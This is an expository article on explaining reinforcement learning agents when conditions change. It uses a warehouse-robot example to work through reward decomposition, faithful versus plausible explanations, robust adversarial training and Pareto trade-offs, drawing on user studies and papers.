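# Explaining reinforcement learning agents when conditions change

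## What it means to explain an agent in unfamiliar conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make that behaviour understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they try to explain: the agent's overall behaviour, one stretch of behaviour, or a single action.

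Explaining an agent is harder in unfamiliar conditions, because the agent learnt what follows from its actions before the conditions changed. Consider an invented example, to which later sections return. A warehouse robot carries goods from the shelves to a packing station, either by a short ramp that is quick but steep and loud, or by a long corridor that is slow but level. Its reward is the sum of five penalties, for time, energy, collisions, cargo damage and noise. The ramp was dry throughout training, but some weeks after the robot goes into service, a spill makes the ramp slippery.

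### States, actions and expected reward

Researchers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the robot's position, load, and battery charge), a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

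The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the first counts for about a third of its face value. The action value is the average return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and keeps to its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

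An agent does not know these averages and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, a standard method, it corrects its estimate a little after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and one based on the latest step. Saying that an agent "expects" some reward is shorthand for saying that it has learned such an estimate from the steps it took in training.

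Suppose, with γ = 1 for simplicity, that the robot's estimated returns at the junction are −7 for the ramp and −9 for the corridor, so it takes the ramp. Routine penalties account for −6.8 of the ramp's estimate. The other −0.2 comes from a 1% chance of a slip, which would bring a penalty of 20 for collision and damaged cargo.

### Where a change can enter

Real robots rarely have direct access to the state. They receive an observation o, such as a camera image, which depends on the state with probability p(o | s). Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Causal-Origin Taxonomy of Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write one step of interaction as a product of five factors:

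p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · π(a | o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A distribution shift is a change in at least one of them. Separating them is useful because two shifts can have similar effects, such as fewer deliveries, but different causes that require different remedies.

Gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the squares of a board, illustrate the differences. A new layout changes the starting states. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has an agent learn a route on one board, then puts obstacles across that route. Even one freed square is a major shift for an agent with experience of a single layout. The transition dynamics change when the same action has new consequences. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) tests this in a gridworld by raising or lowering the probability that the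 agent moves in the intended direction rather than a random wrong one. The spill on the ramp is a change of this sort. A change of reward gives the same movements a different value, as when a warehouse starts to penalize noise more heavily at night. A change of observation alters what the agent sees of an unchanged world, as when someone moves the camera. The remaining factor is the policy's implementation. Rounding a network's numbers more coarsely, for instance, can alter the action it outputs.

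Wibowo and colleagues tested all five on a 30-by-30 board with ten obstacles and one goal. They used three common learning methods, DQN, A2C and PPO. DQN estimates action values with a neural network and learns from stored experience, while A2C and PPO learn from fresh experience. The shift came after episode 250 of 400, and the agents kept learning afterwards. The table gives mean success rates in per cent over five runs, for the 50 episodes before the shift and the 150 after it.

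| What changed | DQN (95.8 before) | A2C (81.3 before) | PPO (about 73 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| Transition dynamics | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| Reward | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Observation | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| Policy implementation | 86.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 |

DQN's performance fell most when the observation changed, a shift that did not reduce PPO's performance. PPO's fell most when the dynamics changed. The figures combine the damage from the shift with the recovery afterward, and PPO may still have been improving when the shift came, which would explain its two rises. Results also varied widely between runs. The experiment still supports the conclusion that success under one kind of change is poor evidence about another. It tested agents under changed conditions but did not test explanations.

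### Frozen, robust and learning agents

The day after the spill, the robot's operator, who supervises it and can stop it, sees it take the corridor. The robot seems to have adapted. At least three different agents could behave this way, and a good explanation would be different for each.

One robot has a frozen policy, meaning that it no longer learns. If its route has changed, its input must have changed. Perhaps the camera picked up a shine on the floor. If no sensor had registered the liquid, the robot would have gone up the ramp as before. The explanation therefore has to identify the input that changed the robot's choice and whether the robot had encountered anything like it in training. If it had not, the robot is in an out-of-distribution state and its action values there are extrapolations, which can fail badly. Wibowo and colleagues collect benchmark results that include a simulated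 running robot whose policy, learnt without noise, earned a return of 5,751. Modest random noise in its observations cut the return to 901, and noise of the same nominal size in its actions cut it to 3,790.

However, some agents can change their behavior even when their parameters are frozen, because they carry a memory from step to step. Wibowo and colleagues list several that adjust to a new maze or a heavier limb through that memory alone. These agents' actions depend partly on the recent past, so an explanation that covers only the current camera image leaves out part of the cause.

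A robust policy is one that engineers have trained to handle disturbances, often by domain randomization, in which they vary friction, mass or lighting in the simulator so that the agent learns to cope with the whole range. Such a robot might have been taking the corridor for weeks, whether or not there was a spill, because the ramp was too risky on average over the floors it trained on. The operator needs to know the range of disturbances in training, whether the present floor lies inside it, and how much time the robot loses on dry days in exchange for the protection. The protection can be limited to certain kinds of change. In simulated hand-manipulation tasks, a method named PIE-G succeeded about 86 per cent of the time in training and 60 per cent under severe changes of colour, but only 16 per cent under severe changes to the camera view.

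Engineers can randomise only the conditions they think of. In *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, Nicolás Cardozo and Ivana Dusparic (2021) separate known unknowns, which a system has not experienced but has some means of handling, from unknown unknowns, which neither the system nor its designers foresaw. Randomising friction over a range of coefficients deals with known unknowns.

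The third possibility is a robot that keeps learning. It slipped a few times, its estimate for the ramp fell below −9, and it switched away from the ramp. An explanation of this agent needs a date, because yesterday's may describe action values that have since changed, and it should show which experiences moved the estimate. Continued learning does not guarantee that the agent discovers a change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) uses test environments where the agent cannot see the change and has to experience it. In one, touching lava loses the agent a point and ends the episode, until the experimenter makes the lava harmless, which opens a shortcut. DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings, never found the shortcut. An agent that avoids the lava never gets the experience that would correct what it has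 learned, and an operator cannot tell from its steady performance that its knowledge is out of date. Balloch measured adaptation in these experiments and did not test explanations.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one choice, such as a robot's decision to take a ramp this morning. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for example that the robot takes the ramp whenever its battery is more than a third full. The difference matters when conditions change, because a global explanation based on the robot's behaviour in training may not cover a wet floor.

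Contrastive explanations answer questions of the form "why this rather than that?", such as why the robot took the ramp rather than the corridor. One method, reward decomposition, compares the two routes component by component. A counterfactual explanation, as Saulières defines it, identifies the part of the input, in this case the state, that would have to differ for the policy to choose a different action. Saulières notes that such methods are under-represented in reinforcement learning. An example is "With a fragile load it would have taken the corridor", which is a claim about the robot's policy, not about whether the corridor would in fact have been gentler on the load.

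Any of these can be convincing without being right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In one of their examples, a second program learns from human-written explanations to produce a text for each decision. Because it is trained to write what people would write, its texts will tend to be plausible, but nothing makes them reflect how the decision was made. They argue that when much depends on the explanation, plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. They write about language processing, but their definitions apply readily to agents.

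Faithfulness is also hard to establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

### True of the agent, true of the world

The robot from the earlier example now has a frozen policy and no sensor that detects the liquid. The chance of a slip on the ramp has risen from 1 to 30 per cent, so the ramp's average return is now −6.8 − 0.3 × 20 = −12.8, against −9 for the corridor. The robot still estimates −7 for the ramp and −9 for the corridor, so it drives up the ramp. When the operator asks why, the explanation cites those two estimates. This is faithful to the agent, but it is wrong about the warehouse by nearly 6 points on the ramp, enough to reverse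 which route is better.

Both kinds of truth are useful, for different purposes. The operator can use the robot's estimates to predict what it will do next, but needs evidence about the floor to justify letting it proceed.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, built a method that keeps to the agent's side of this line. An action value is a single number, and it does not reveal which future the agent has in view: −7 could stand for a cheap trip with a small risk or a dearer one with none. They prove that where several policies are equally good, nobody can reliably recover the expected future from the values afterwards. So they record it during training. Alongside Q, the agent keeps a "belief map" H(s, a), which holds the discounted number of times it expects to visit each later state and action. Whenever Q changes, H changes by the same kind of rule:

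H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

The term 1(s, a) counts the present visit, and a\* is the action with the highest value in the next state. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the products gives Q(s, a). The match is exact if the agent stores its values in a table and both tables start at zero, but it is not guaranteed to be exact with neural networks.

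In a blackjack experiment, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learnt from a small, fixed stock of experience. The second agent's belief map gave too much weight to going bust after another card, which explains why it tended to stop early. This explanation described the agent accurately, even though the agent's expectations about the game were wrong. Because the rules of blackjack had not changed, the experiment shows the effect of poor training and does not test explanations under a shift.

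An operator cannot reliably detect a shift just by comparing the belief map with what then happens, because chance and systematic errors in the learning method can also cause a mismatch. When Yau and colleagues made this comparison for an agent that balances a pole on a cart, the two disagreed even though the environment had not changed. They attributed the disagreement to the agent's coarse view of its own state, which made its predictions more uncertain than the simulation warranted.

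A similar distinction applies to models that only make predictions. Shapley values divide a model's output among its input features, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right way to compute them depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. Being true to the model requires querying it on combinations of features that never arise in practice, a known drawback that *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes. This is less of a drawback for an agent after a shift, because the agent may now face combinations that never arose in training. Being true to the data doesn't make an explanation true to the changed world, because the data were recorded before the change and, in the robot's case, show a dry ramp.

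An explanation can also fit the conditions but be wrong about the policy. Suppose the robot does take the corridor after the spill, and the operator reads that it is avoiding a slippery floor. The floor is slippery and the corridor is the better route, so nothing in the warehouse contradicts the explanation. But the policy is responding to the spill's dark color. In training, dark patches on the ramp were the shadows of people standing in the way, so the policy learned to avoid them, and it would send the robot straight up the ramp if the spill were clear water.

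## Comparing actions by reward component

An operator who guesses at a robot's reasons can be wrong, as with the robot that was avoiding a dark patch when its operator thought it was avoiding a slippery floor. Reward decomposition replaces some of this guesswork with the values the agent uses to choose actions. It applies when the reward is a sum of meaningful parts. The agent learns a separate action value for each part, and the operator compares two actions part by part.

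### One action value for each component

Write the reward as R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a), where c runs over the reward components. The component value Q_c(s, a) is the total future reward of type c that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the component values add up to the ordinary action value:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

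The agent takes the action with the highest sum. To explain why it prefers a₁ to a₂, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, subtract one set of component values from the other:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason for a₂. Suppose the warehouse robot carries a fragile load, which makes the ramp a worse prospect than before, and both routes are dry. Its estimates might be these:

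| Component | Ramp | Corridor | Corridor minus ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Energy | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Collisions | −4.5 | −1 | +3.5 |
| Cargo damage | −2.5 | −0.5 | +2 |
| Noise | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −13 | −11 | +2 |

The robot takes the corridor. It expects to lose 4 points on time and energy and to gain 6 on everything else.

Five differences are easy to read, but the reward for an agent that plays Dota 2, a team video game, has more than ten components. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation. Its main part is the smallest set of gains whose sum exceeds the total losses. To find it, one adds the gains from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds that total. The robot's losses total 4. The gain from fewer collisions is only 3.5, but less cargo damage raises the sum to 5.5, so the explanation can leave out the half-point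 gain for noise. So the robot takes the corridor because it expects fewer collisions and less cargo damage, which together outweigh all the losses.

The rest of the definition identifies the losses that make both gains necessary. Without the smaller gain, on cargo damage, only the 3.5-point gain on collisions remains. The 3-point loss on time does not exceed this, but the combined 4-point loss on time and energy does, so both losses are included. If the corridor had been worse only on time, the gain on collisions would have been enough to outweigh the loss. If one action is better on every component, there are no losses to outweigh and both sets are empty.

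"Sufficient" here means sufficient according to the agent's estimates. Suppose somebody spills oil in the corridor, where no sensor registers it. The corridor's true collision penalty rises from 1 to 7, and its true total falls to −17, which is 4 points worse than the ramp's. A robot with a frozen policy still computes −11 for the corridor and takes it, and the explanation is still fewer collisions and less damage. As with the wet ramp, the explanation matches the agent's estimates but is wrong about the warehouse. The corridor's collision penalty is now 2.5 points larger than the ramp's, not 3.5 points smaller as in the explanation.

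The components at least give the operator a specific estimate to check. The robot's margin is 2 points, so the corridor is the better route only while its true collision penalty stays below 3. An operator who knows about the oil can see that the choice depends on expected collisions and has grounds to stop the robot, but one who doesn't know will find the explanation as convincing as it was the day before.

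The reward components cannot fully explain an agent's choice. For the robot that learned to avoid dark patches, the differences would show that it expects collisions on the ramp, but not that a dark colour caused it to expect them. The differences also cover only the objectives that the designer wrote into the reward.

Component values are more useful after a change in the reward itself. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives each component a weight, so that the action value becomes Q(s, a) = Σ_c w_c Q_c(s, a). Because the weights are separate from the component values, an operator can change them and recompute the totals without retraining. If time counts double on a busy day, the ramp totals −16 and the corridor −17, so the ramp becomes the better next move. These totals assume that the robot then follows its old policy, which may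 not be the best one for the new weights. A spill is harder to handle because it changes the true component values, and no choice of weights corrects the learned ones.

### The future each component describes

The component values have to refer to the policy the agent actually follows. Some methods do not meet this requirement, even when the environment has not changed.

Researchers used reward decomposition to speed up learning before anyone used it for explanation. In the best-known example, *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) built a network with one output "head" per reward component, and the agent acts on the sum of the outputs. A single component usually depends on few features of the state, so its value is easier to learn than the total. They tested the idea on a 10-by-10 board where an agent collects five fruits from ten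 possible places, with one component per place. Their agent learned much better than a DQN agent with the same network, and on the video game Ms. Pac-Man it scored above human level.

Each head corrects its estimate by looking to its own best next action:

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

The trouble comes from this maximum, which makes each component value describe a future in which the agent acts for that component alone. The robot's noise value would be calculated as if it next did whatever is quietest, such as standing still, and its time value as if it hurried, but no policy does both. Van Seijen and colleagues note that the sum of such values generally does not lead to the optimal policy, and they accept this in exchange for easier learning. In the fruit task, their best results came from valuing each component under a policy that moves at random. Those values do add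 up correctly, but to the value of moving at random, which is again not what the agent does.

Juozapaitis and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead. In Cliffworld, a small board with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure, an agent with the hybrid architecture reached the square directly below the larger treasure, then kept moving right into a wall until the episode ran out. Its component values showed that, for each action that did not end the episode, it expected both the treasure and a reward for gold. The treasure head predicted reward as if the agent would go on to take the treasure, and the gold head as if it would go on to collect the gold. Because taking the treasure ended the episode, the agent kept putting it off in expectation of gold that it never collected.

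Their remedy, decomposed reward Q-learning, uses the same next action to update every component, so that all the values are estimates for the same future behaviour. The agent first finds the action a⁺ with the highest sum Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′), then moves each component's value towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺). Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that if the agent stores its values in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. Cliffworld is small enough to solve exactly, so they could also measure the error of the neural-network version. Its average deviation from the true component values fell almost to zero, while that of the hybrid architecture stayed large.

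They then turned to Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down safely. Its reward includes a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing, and "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, for instance for getting closer to the pad. The component values showed that, near the landing site, the agent's choices depended on the shaping rewards for speed and distance and hardly at all on the crash penalty. A designer could not have seen this from the total value. The component values also exposed a fault in training. The hybrid agent had large positive values for components that could only be negative, and Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to the numerical optimiser, which let small early mistakes compound. An operator can make the same check on the warehouse robot under any conditions, because all five of its components are penalties and a positive value for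 any of them is a mistake.

### What people learn from reward bars

Researchers usually display component values as bars, one per component for each available action. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested these bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken a course in AI. The participants watched a trained agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which of four objects the tank would attack, and then saw what it did. One group also saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Saliency maps colour the parts of the input that most affect the values. At the end, everyone described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

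People who had seen both explanations described the agent better than the control group did (F(1, 59) = 8.37, p = 0.005). To isolate the effect of the bars, Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen them, with or without the maps, with everyone who had not. Those who had seen the bars described the agent better (F(1, 122) = 6.45, p = 0.012). The same comparison for the maps was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

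Predictions were more mixed, and they did not improve over the session. The bars seemed to help at three decisions involving an enemy tank. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, but many participants expected it to attack the tank because it was weak or threatened a friendly city. The two groups with reward bars predicted best at all three. At another decision, everyone who had only the bars predicted wrongly, apparently because they overlooked how much weight the agent gave its own health. At three other decisions, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst.

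*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) is a longer account of the experiment that adds results on workload. On a standard questionnaire, people who had seen reward bars reported more mental demand than those who had seen only saliency maps (t(90) = 2.73, p = 0.007).

The most instructive result concerns a flaw in the agent, whose values for damage to friendly forts were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, as if it would later harm its own side. Anderson and colleagues called this paranoia and traced it to the learning method, a decomposed form of SARSA. SARSA updates each value using the next action the agent actually takes in training, including random exploratory ones, and some of those random attacks hit friends. Although the agent stopped exploring after training and seemed never to attack a friend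 unless it had no alternative, its values still reflected the random attacks. The bars therefore showed the agent's predictions correctly, but those predictions were wrong about its own future behaviour. Only eight participants noticed the flaw. All eight had seen the reward bars, but so had about fifty others who missed it.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether reward bars reveal an agent's priorities. They trained agents with different rewards to drive on a simulated highway and to play Pacman. Online participants (127 for the highway and 159 for Pacman, after exclusions) judged which of two reward components an agent prioritized, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane. Half of the conditions included reward bars. Some participants saw states where the choice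 of action made a large difference to the expected reward, while others saw a random sample of the agent's experience.

Bars improved people's judgements in both settings. Among people who saw decisive states, the advantage was significant on the highway (U = 571, p = 0.018) and stronger in Pacman (p < 0.001). One highway agent, "Fast and Furious", earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, a difference that is easy to miss. People who saw bars with decisive states judged it correctly 55 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent with bars and random states, and 26 and 18 per cent without bars. Participants with bars did not feel noticeably more confident or satisfied than those who had watched videos of decisive states, so an operator's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor measure of how much they learned from it.

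Septon and colleagues regard the bars as faithful because the agent learns the values in training and acts on them. However, they trained their agents with the hybrid architecture, updating each head separately, and Juozapaitis and colleagues had shown that values learned this way may not describe the policy the agent follows. Participants' success at the task does not establish that the bars are faithful, because a participant could rank an agent's priorities from the bars' relative heights even if the bars did not accurately show what would happen next.

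Bars also don't show what the alternative action would have led to. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, added short clips that do. At each state, a simulator makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy for a fixed number of steps. The simulator then returns to the original state and continues with the preferred action. The viewer sees the two outcomes side by side for the states where the agent's estimates of them differ most. In one study, 90 people each saw a single type of explanation (bars, clips or both). In another, 50 people saw all three types, each with a different agent. In both studies, people made significantly more correct judgements of the agents' preferences with bars and clips together than with either alone. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual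 Action Outcomes*, report the same advantage for a method of this kind called COViz.

For the warehouse robot, such clips would be only as up to date as the simulator. If the simulated corridor is still dry, the clips will repeat the robot's mistake more vividly. If an engineer adds the oil to the simulator, the clips will show the robot skidding while the bars still show few expected collisions, and the contradiction would be a useful warning. All of these user studies used agents in the environments where they had trained, so the results show how well people read component values, but not what happens when those values go out of date.

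### Explaining caution

Robust policies need a different comparison. A robot trained against disturbances may keep well away from an edge even though the direct route would earn more reward on an undisturbed run. Ordinary component values can then favour the direct route, which the robot rejected. *RAISE* (Robust and Adversarially Informed Safe Explanations, 2026), by two researchers at the University of Tsukuba, extends reward decomposition to such policies.

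They work with a noisy-action robust Markov decision process, a setting that Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2019. Two learners share the controls. The protagonist chooses an action a_P to maximise the return, an adversary chooses a_A to minimise it, and the environment executes a mixture of the two:

m_α(a_P, a_A) = (1 − α)a_P + αa_A

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the disturbance. The researchers use 0.1, so the adversary controls a tenth of every action. The mixture makes sense only for continuous actions, such as the torque on a wheel, because a choice between a ramp and a corridor cannot be averaged. It is practical because engineers can add a disturbance to a real robot's motor commands more easily than they can change its friction or weight.

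Let m stand for the action that the environment executes. The ordinary robust update then assumes that after this step the protagonist chooses as well as it can against the adversary's worst reply:

Q(s, m) ← r(s, m) + γ E[ max min Q(s′, m_α(a_P′, a_A′)) ]

The maximum is over the protagonist's next action a_P′ and the minimum over the adversary's, a_A′. For the component version, the agent first solves this max–min problem for the sum of the components, Σ_c Q_c. The solution is one pair of next actions, whose mixture can be called m\*. Every component then uses it:

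Q_c(s, m) ← r_c(s, m) + γ E[ Q_c(s′, m\*) ]

This is the remedy of Juozapaitis and colleagues with an adversary added. The adversary tries to lower the total across all components. If each component had its own adversary, the noise value would describe the noisiest possible future and the energy value would describe the most wasteful one, and those two futures could not both happen.

The components add up to the ordinary robust value. When their updates are added together, the rewards r_c sum to r, and the values Q_c(s′, m\*) sum to the value of the total at m\*. Since m\* is by definition the max–min solution for that total, the sum changes exactly as an ordinary robust value would. Repeated updates converge because each round shrinks the gap between any two estimates. If two value functions differ by at most ε anywhere, their max–min values also differ by at most ε, and discounting reduces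 the gap to γε. Any starting estimate therefore converges to the ordinary robust value.

The proof covers only the sum of the components, but an explanation depends on their individual values. An error of +5 in one component and −5 in another would leave the sum correct but make the explanation wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues needed a separate argument to show that the individual components converge when there is no adversary, and *RAISE* does not extend that argument to the robust case. The guarantee also does not apply to the practical algorithm, which approximates the updates with a separate neural network for each component.

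To explain a choice, the researchers compare the protagonist's action a with an alternative b under the same disturbance, a_A, which is the one that the trained adversary would apply in that state. Let x be the action that results from mixing a with this disturbance, and y the one that results from mixing b with it. The two differ on component c by

D_c = Q_c(s, x) − Q_c(s, y)

and the researchers divide this by the total size of all the differences:

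Δ_c = D_c / Σ_k |D_k|

They then look for the smallest set of gains that covers the losses, as before, and put the result into a template sentence that names the disturbance and the components that mattered. Because of the division, Δ_c is a share, not an amount. A value of 0.9 for safety means that safety accounts for 90% of the difference between the actions, but that difference could be as large as the loss of a robot or as small as a fraction of a point, so an operator would want to know its size as well.

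The shared disturbance can also make the best robust action lose the comparison, even if every learned value is exact, because it is the worst disturbance for a but not necessarily for b. Suppose a robot is in the middle of a narrow bridge and the disturbance pushes it to the left. Steering slightly to the right works better than going straight against that push, but it would work worse against a push to the right, so going straight may still be the best robust action.

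### Cliffworld and Hopper

The first experiments in *RAISE* tested only the policies. The researchers trained them on three simulated robots, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, and then ran them in 121 combinations of mass and friction, 120 of them new. The component version was about as robust as the existing robust method, and both did better than DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. But the researchers chose the saved policy for each method by how many of these same combinations it did well in, so the scores are probably too high.

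They tested the explanations in a continuous version of Cliffworld, where a point mass has to reach a goal between two cliffs. The reward has three components: falling off a cliff, reaching the goal, and remaining distance. Standard DDPG learned to run along the edge of the cliff, while the robust policy stayed away from it. At five states along the two routes, they asked why the robust action was better than the DDPG action.

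At the start, the cliff component had a share of 0.92, which fits a policy beginning a detour for safety. The result was less expected halfway along the DDPG route, close to the cliff, where the robust action came out worse on the cliff component (−0.27) and better on the goal (0.66). The researchers offer two explanations. The robust policy may never have visited this state in training, so its values there are wrong, or the values may be right because the disturbance could keep the agent from the goal. Their experiment cannot show which is correct, because they judge an explanation by whether it fits what a person would expect of a careful agent. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

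The researchers then compared the two actions without the adversary, using the same learned values. The explanation changed at three of the five states. Midway along the robust route, the leading reason switched from the goal to the cliff. At both states near the goal, every component now favoured the DDPG action, so none could be cited in favour of the robust one. There is a good argument for keeping the adversary in, whatever people find intuitive, because the policy learned to maximise its value under disturbance. The result also shows that the comparison can be sensitive to small changes, since removing a disturbance that made up a tenth of the action was enough to reverse it.

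The researchers also ran a more demanding test, in which they fixed the expected answer in advance. They replaced the vertical part of the robust action with full force either towards or away from the cliff, and asked why the original action was better. Directly above the cliff, the cliff component should lead the explanation when the alternative pushes the agent towards the edge. Among the positions with an explanation, it led in 61.9 per cent when the alternative pushed towards the cliff and 16.7 per cent when it pushed away, so the components do respond to the danger in the alternative, but not always.

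In 35 to 45 per cent of the states that the robust policy visited, the learned values favoured the DDPG action overall, so the method returned "none" instead of an explanation. Most of these cases, 70 to 85 per cent, were near-ties, in which the component differences came to no more than 5 per cent of the total size of the values. Returning "none" is reasonable in near-ties, because any stated reason would be mostly noise. The remaining cases, 5 to 14 per cent of all visited states, are harder to explain, because the agent's own values favoured an action it did not take by a larger margin. The researchers suggest unfamiliar states and errors in the learned values as causes, and the shared disturbance could be another.

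In this test, "none" hardly became more common as conditions grew stranger, which limits its use as an alarm for operators. The researchers mixed random noise into the robust policy's actions, and the rate of "none" did not change notably until noise made up half of each action, when it rose slightly.

Only the Hopper experiment examined explanations under a real change in the environment's dynamics. Hopper is a one-legged robot with three motorised joints, and its reward has components for forward speed, control cost (a penalty for large torques) and staying upright. After training, the researchers doubled the robot's mass. It fell over under the DDPG policy but not under the robust policy. For five random starting states, they compared the two policies' actions in the state just before the DDPG-controlled robot fell. In one trial, the robust policy's torques were (−0.98, 0.99, −1.0), DDPG's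 were (−0.63, −0.49, −1.0), and the adversary's were (1, 1, 1). With α = 0.1, the executed torques being compared were therefore about (−0.78, 0.99, −0.80) for the robust policy and (−0.47, −0.34, −0.80) for DDPG.

Averaged over the five starts, the share for survival was 0.78 ± 0.14, the share for control cost was −0.04 ± 0.25, and forward speed made almost no difference. *RAISE* interprets this as the robust policy trading energy efficiency for staying upright. The survival figure is consistent across the trials, but it comes from moments just before a fall, when survival was bound to matter.

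The control-cost figure cannot support the claim of a sacrifice. A standard deviation of 0.25 over five trials gives a standard error of about 0.11, nearly three times the size of the mean, so the true average could easily be zero or positive. The robust action uses more torque in the single trial above, but a component value also includes all the effort that follows, and the learned values do not differ reliably across the trials.

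A more basic difficulty is that the agent learned its component values at the original mass and did not update them. The explanation therefore shows what the agent would expect from each action if the robot still had its training weight and a tenth of its motor command were disturbed. The method does not establish that such a disturbance resembles a doubling of weight. The robust policy stayed upright, so its values were directionally right about survival, but the experiment did not measure whether the size of any component was still correct. The researchers could have checked this by starting the heavier robot from the same five states, taking each of the two actions in turn, letting the robust policy continue, and adding up the three rewards separately.

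## Contrasting the chosen policy with alternative trade-offs

Reward decomposition compares two next actions and assumes that the agent follows its usual policy after either. An operator may ask a broader question, such as why the robot works slowly and carefully all day when it could work faster. Answering this requires comparing whole policies by what each would achieve on every objective.

Many alternatives are not worth showing because they are simply worse. *MO-Playground* (2026) defines one policy as dominating another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. Switching between two Pareto-optimal policies that perform differently improves one objective and worsens another, so comparing them shows the trade-off. The right trade-off can also change with conditions. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy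 for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a walking robot that should hurry when it has plenty of energy and conserve it when it has little.

### What a choice reveals about the weights

Suppose the warehouse robot's only objectives are to minimize time and collisions. It can take the corridor, the ramp at full speed, or the ramp at half speed. In the table, lower numbers are better, and w is the preference weight on collisions.

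| Policy | Time | Collisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | 1 | 6 + w |
| Slow ramp | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 + 2.5w |
| Fast ramp | 3 | 4.5 | 3 + 4.5w |

No policy dominates another. The fast and slow ramps have equal totals at w = 0.75, as do the slow ramp and the corridor at w = 1. The fast ramp is therefore best when w is below 0.75, the slow ramp when it is between 0.75 and 1, and the corridor when it is above 1.

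An operator who knows the costs and sees the robot take the slow ramp can infer that w is between 0.75 and 1, but not its exact value. The operator can infer even less from a robot in the corridor, whose w could be 1.1 or 50. If a route opened around the outside of the building with costs of 9 and 0.5, a robot with a w of 1.1 would stay in the corridor, while one with a w of 50 would take the detour.

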